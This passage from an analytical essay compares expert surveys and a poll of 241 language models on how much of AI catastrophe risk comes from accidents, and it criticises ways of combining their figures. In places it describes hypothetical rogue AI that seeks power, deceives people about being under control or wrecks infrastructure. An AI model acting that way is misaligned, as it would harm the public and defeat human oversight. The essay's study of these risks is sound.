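Another expert expected many slightly misaligned narrow systems, which maximise profit or manage a power grid, rather than a single superintelligence. That would mean more frequent but smaller disasters. Others thought of misaligned agents carrying out sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure. Some doubted that AI has goals of its own.

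Experts' reasons for worrying about unreliable AI fit the accident pathway better. One expert thought a catastrophe was possible if national infrastructure or defence systems depend on fragile AI components and have no backup. The same expert thought stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight would make most of the harm less severe.

Accidents also appear in categories with different names. The MIT researchers explain that "dangerous capabilities", which had a 21.5% chance of catastrophe without new measures, can do harm through misuse, misalignment or unintended failures. Under "competitive dynamics", at 16.6%, one expert mentioned a rogue AI that takes down critical infrastructure and AI agents that together set off a financial meltdown. The figure for unreliable AI therefore leaves out many accidents, and adding the figures for these other categories wouldn't fix that, because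 the categories overlap.

### A catastrophe far smaller than extinction

The study's threshold is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to learn about extinction. A harm can meet it by causing a million deaths, only about one in 8,000 of the people alive today. A large enough financial loss also counts, even if nobody dies, so a faulty update that stopped payments in several countries for weeks could qualify. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says that harms such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy across a whole civilisation count too.

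The XPT's AI experts gave a median of 0.35% for AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030. The Delphi experts' figure for misaligned AI alone, about 17%, is nearly 50 times as high. Someone who held both views would expect at most about one in 50 misaligned-AI catastrophes to kill a tenth of humanity, and fewer still to cause extinction. The two groups were different people who answered three years apart, and the Delphi experts rated their own specialities, which they may worry about more than others do. But the Delphi survey's lower threshold for a catastrophe probably explains much of the difference. A low threshold also gives accidents more weight than a question about extinction would.

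### What language models name as the cause

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, ESPAI's general question, word for word. Each model gave a probability, an interval around it, a short explanation and the most likely primary cause. Kauk repeated every query five times and listed the four possible causes in random order.

The median probability was 10%, and nine in ten models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers about causes were even more uniform:

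| Cause | Share of answers | Accidents it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 88% | A very capable AI that takes a flawed objective to an extreme |
| AI race | 10% | Automated warfare that spirals out of control |
| Organisational risks | 1% | A disaster at a developer with a poor safety culture |
| Malicious use | 0% | Hardly any |

The high share for rogue AI may include respondents who did not have power-seeking in mind. The option's full wording describes the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans" and lists four examples: pushing a flawed objective to an extreme, drifting from the original goal, becoming power-seeking, and deceiving people about being under control. Only the third has to involve power-seeking. A superintelligent version of the program that diverts all the river water to a power station would fit the first, even if it never tried to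 stop anyone from closing the canal.

The rogue-AI option describes AI far more intelligent than humans, so it doesn't fit a simple warning program that mistakes sunlight for missiles. The program could fit the AI-race option, but that option also covers two outcomes closer to structural decline: companies replacing workers until society depends on AI, and evolving AIs eventually displacing humanity.

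The options also describe different stages of the same disaster. A race can lead a company to release an AI too early, and the AI can then go rogue. Kauk told the models that the causes can interact and to choose the most important driver, so a model that would have listed both as essential still had to pick one. For the same reason, the 0% for malicious use doesn't mean that the models gave it no probability.

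The cause a model named may also not explain the probability it gave. The required format put the probability first, so a model that answered without a separate reasoning stage produced its number before naming any cause. Like many human respondents, it may not have reached that number by estimating separate causes and combining them.

The 241 models' answers are also far from independent. Kauk thinks that they plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by later training. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mention surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. The models can't all have copied the latest ESPAI median, which is also 10%, because about half of them came out before March 2026 and AI Impacts published that result only in September. But they could have learned from earlier ESPAI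 rounds and many other published estimates.

The 88% may also reflect what people have written about extinction from AI. If most of that writing concerns rogue AI, models will tend to name rogue AI, regardless of how likely it is. The figure would still be evidence about the public debate, but not much about the risk. Kauk found that the probabilities models gave rose with price, from 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. Kauk leaves open whether better models have more information about their own abilities, and that question is also unanswered for the causes they name.

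The queries cost about $35 in total, so someone could easily repeat them with separate options for an AI that seeks power and an AI that recklessly pursues a flawed objective. The answers would still repeat views from the models' training data, but they would show which of the two "rogue AI" refers to in the models' answers.

### Applying the shares to a 10% headline

It is tempting to combine these studies with ESPAI. The latest median for its general version is 10%, and if accidents make up a share s of that, they add

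P(accident causes the outcome) = 10% × s

With s = 18%, for example, the answer is 1.8 percentage points. The trouble starts with choosing s:

| Where the share comes from | What counts as an accident | Share | Part of the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 scenario survey, means | None of the named scenarios and nothing under "other" | 0% | 0 points |
| 2021 scenario survey, means | Easy-to-measure goals | 18% | 1.8 points |
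| 2021 scenario survey, means | Easy-to-measure goals and everything under "other" | 43% | 4.3 points |
| Language models | Organisational risks | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Language models | Organisational risks and the AI race | 11% | 1.1 points |
| Language models | The same, plus all of rogue AI | 99% | 9.9 points |
| Delphi study, with pragmatic efforts | Unreliable AI, compared only with misaligned AI | 36–53% | 3.6–5.3 points |

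The last row uses the two Delphi figures as if unreliable AI and misaligned AI were the only possible causes. If unreliable AI is given 5% and misaligned AI 9%, unreliable AI's share is 5/14, or 36%. If unreliable AI is given 10% instead, its share is 10/19, or 53%.

The results range from zero to nearly the whole headline figure. Some rows are more reasonable than others, since hardly anyone would argue that every vote for rogue AI was about flawed objectives without any power-seeking. But no row is a sound estimate, and narrower definitions alone wouldn't make it one.

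The 10% comes from people who publish on machine learning, but none of the shares come from that group. The 2021 shares come from specialists in AI safety and governance. Even among them, views on war and misuse varied by subfield. Most machine-learning researchers have read much less about takeover, so they might give it a smaller share because they know fewer arguments for it, or a larger one because it is the only AI catastrophe they have heard much about.

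The 2021 survey and ESPAI also count different outcomes. Suppose a respondent to the 2021 survey put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10%, including 2 percentage points for a future in which people stay in charge but AIs with easy-to-measure goals lead them to waste most of their potential. That scenario makes up 20% of her total. ESPAI's general question covers only extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, so she might leave those 2 points out. Her answer would then be 8%, with no share for easy-to-measure goals.

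The change could be more drastic with the Delphi figures. Suppose an expert gives misaligned AI a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe and unreliable AI an 8% chance. She thinks one in ten catastrophes from misaligned AI would end in extinction, but only one in a thousand from unreliable AI. Ignoring overlaps, unreliable AI accounts for 47% of her catastrophe risk but less than 1% of her extinction risk (0.008 of 0.908 percentage points).

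Overlap between categories is harder to correct. For example, a company that fears a rival might skip a safety test and release an agent that wrecks the power grid while pursuing its task. Kauk's models could classify this under the AI race, organisational risks or rogue AI. Delphi experts could count it under competitive dynamics, misaligned goals and lack of robustness at once. Carlier and colleagues also acknowledge that their scenarios partly overlap. The accident share therefore depends on which label a respondent prefers.

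Multiplying a median total by a median share can give the wrong answer even with one population, one outcome and perfect categories. For example, three people might put the total risk at 2%, 10% and 50%, and the accident share at 50%, 20% and 2% respectively. Multiplying the median total of 10% by the median share of 20% gives 2%. But their own accident estimates are 1%, 2% and 1%, so the true median is 1%. Multiplying means can also give the wrong answer, as it did with Dora's and Emil's forecasts.

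The 2021 respondents gave both a total and a division among scenarios, so Carlier and colleagues could have multiplied each person's two answers before taking a median or a mean. However, they published only an abbreviated version of their results. Doing this calculation with the full data would avoid the problems of mixed populations and medians. It still couldn't give a figure for accidents, because respondents had no option that meant only an accident.
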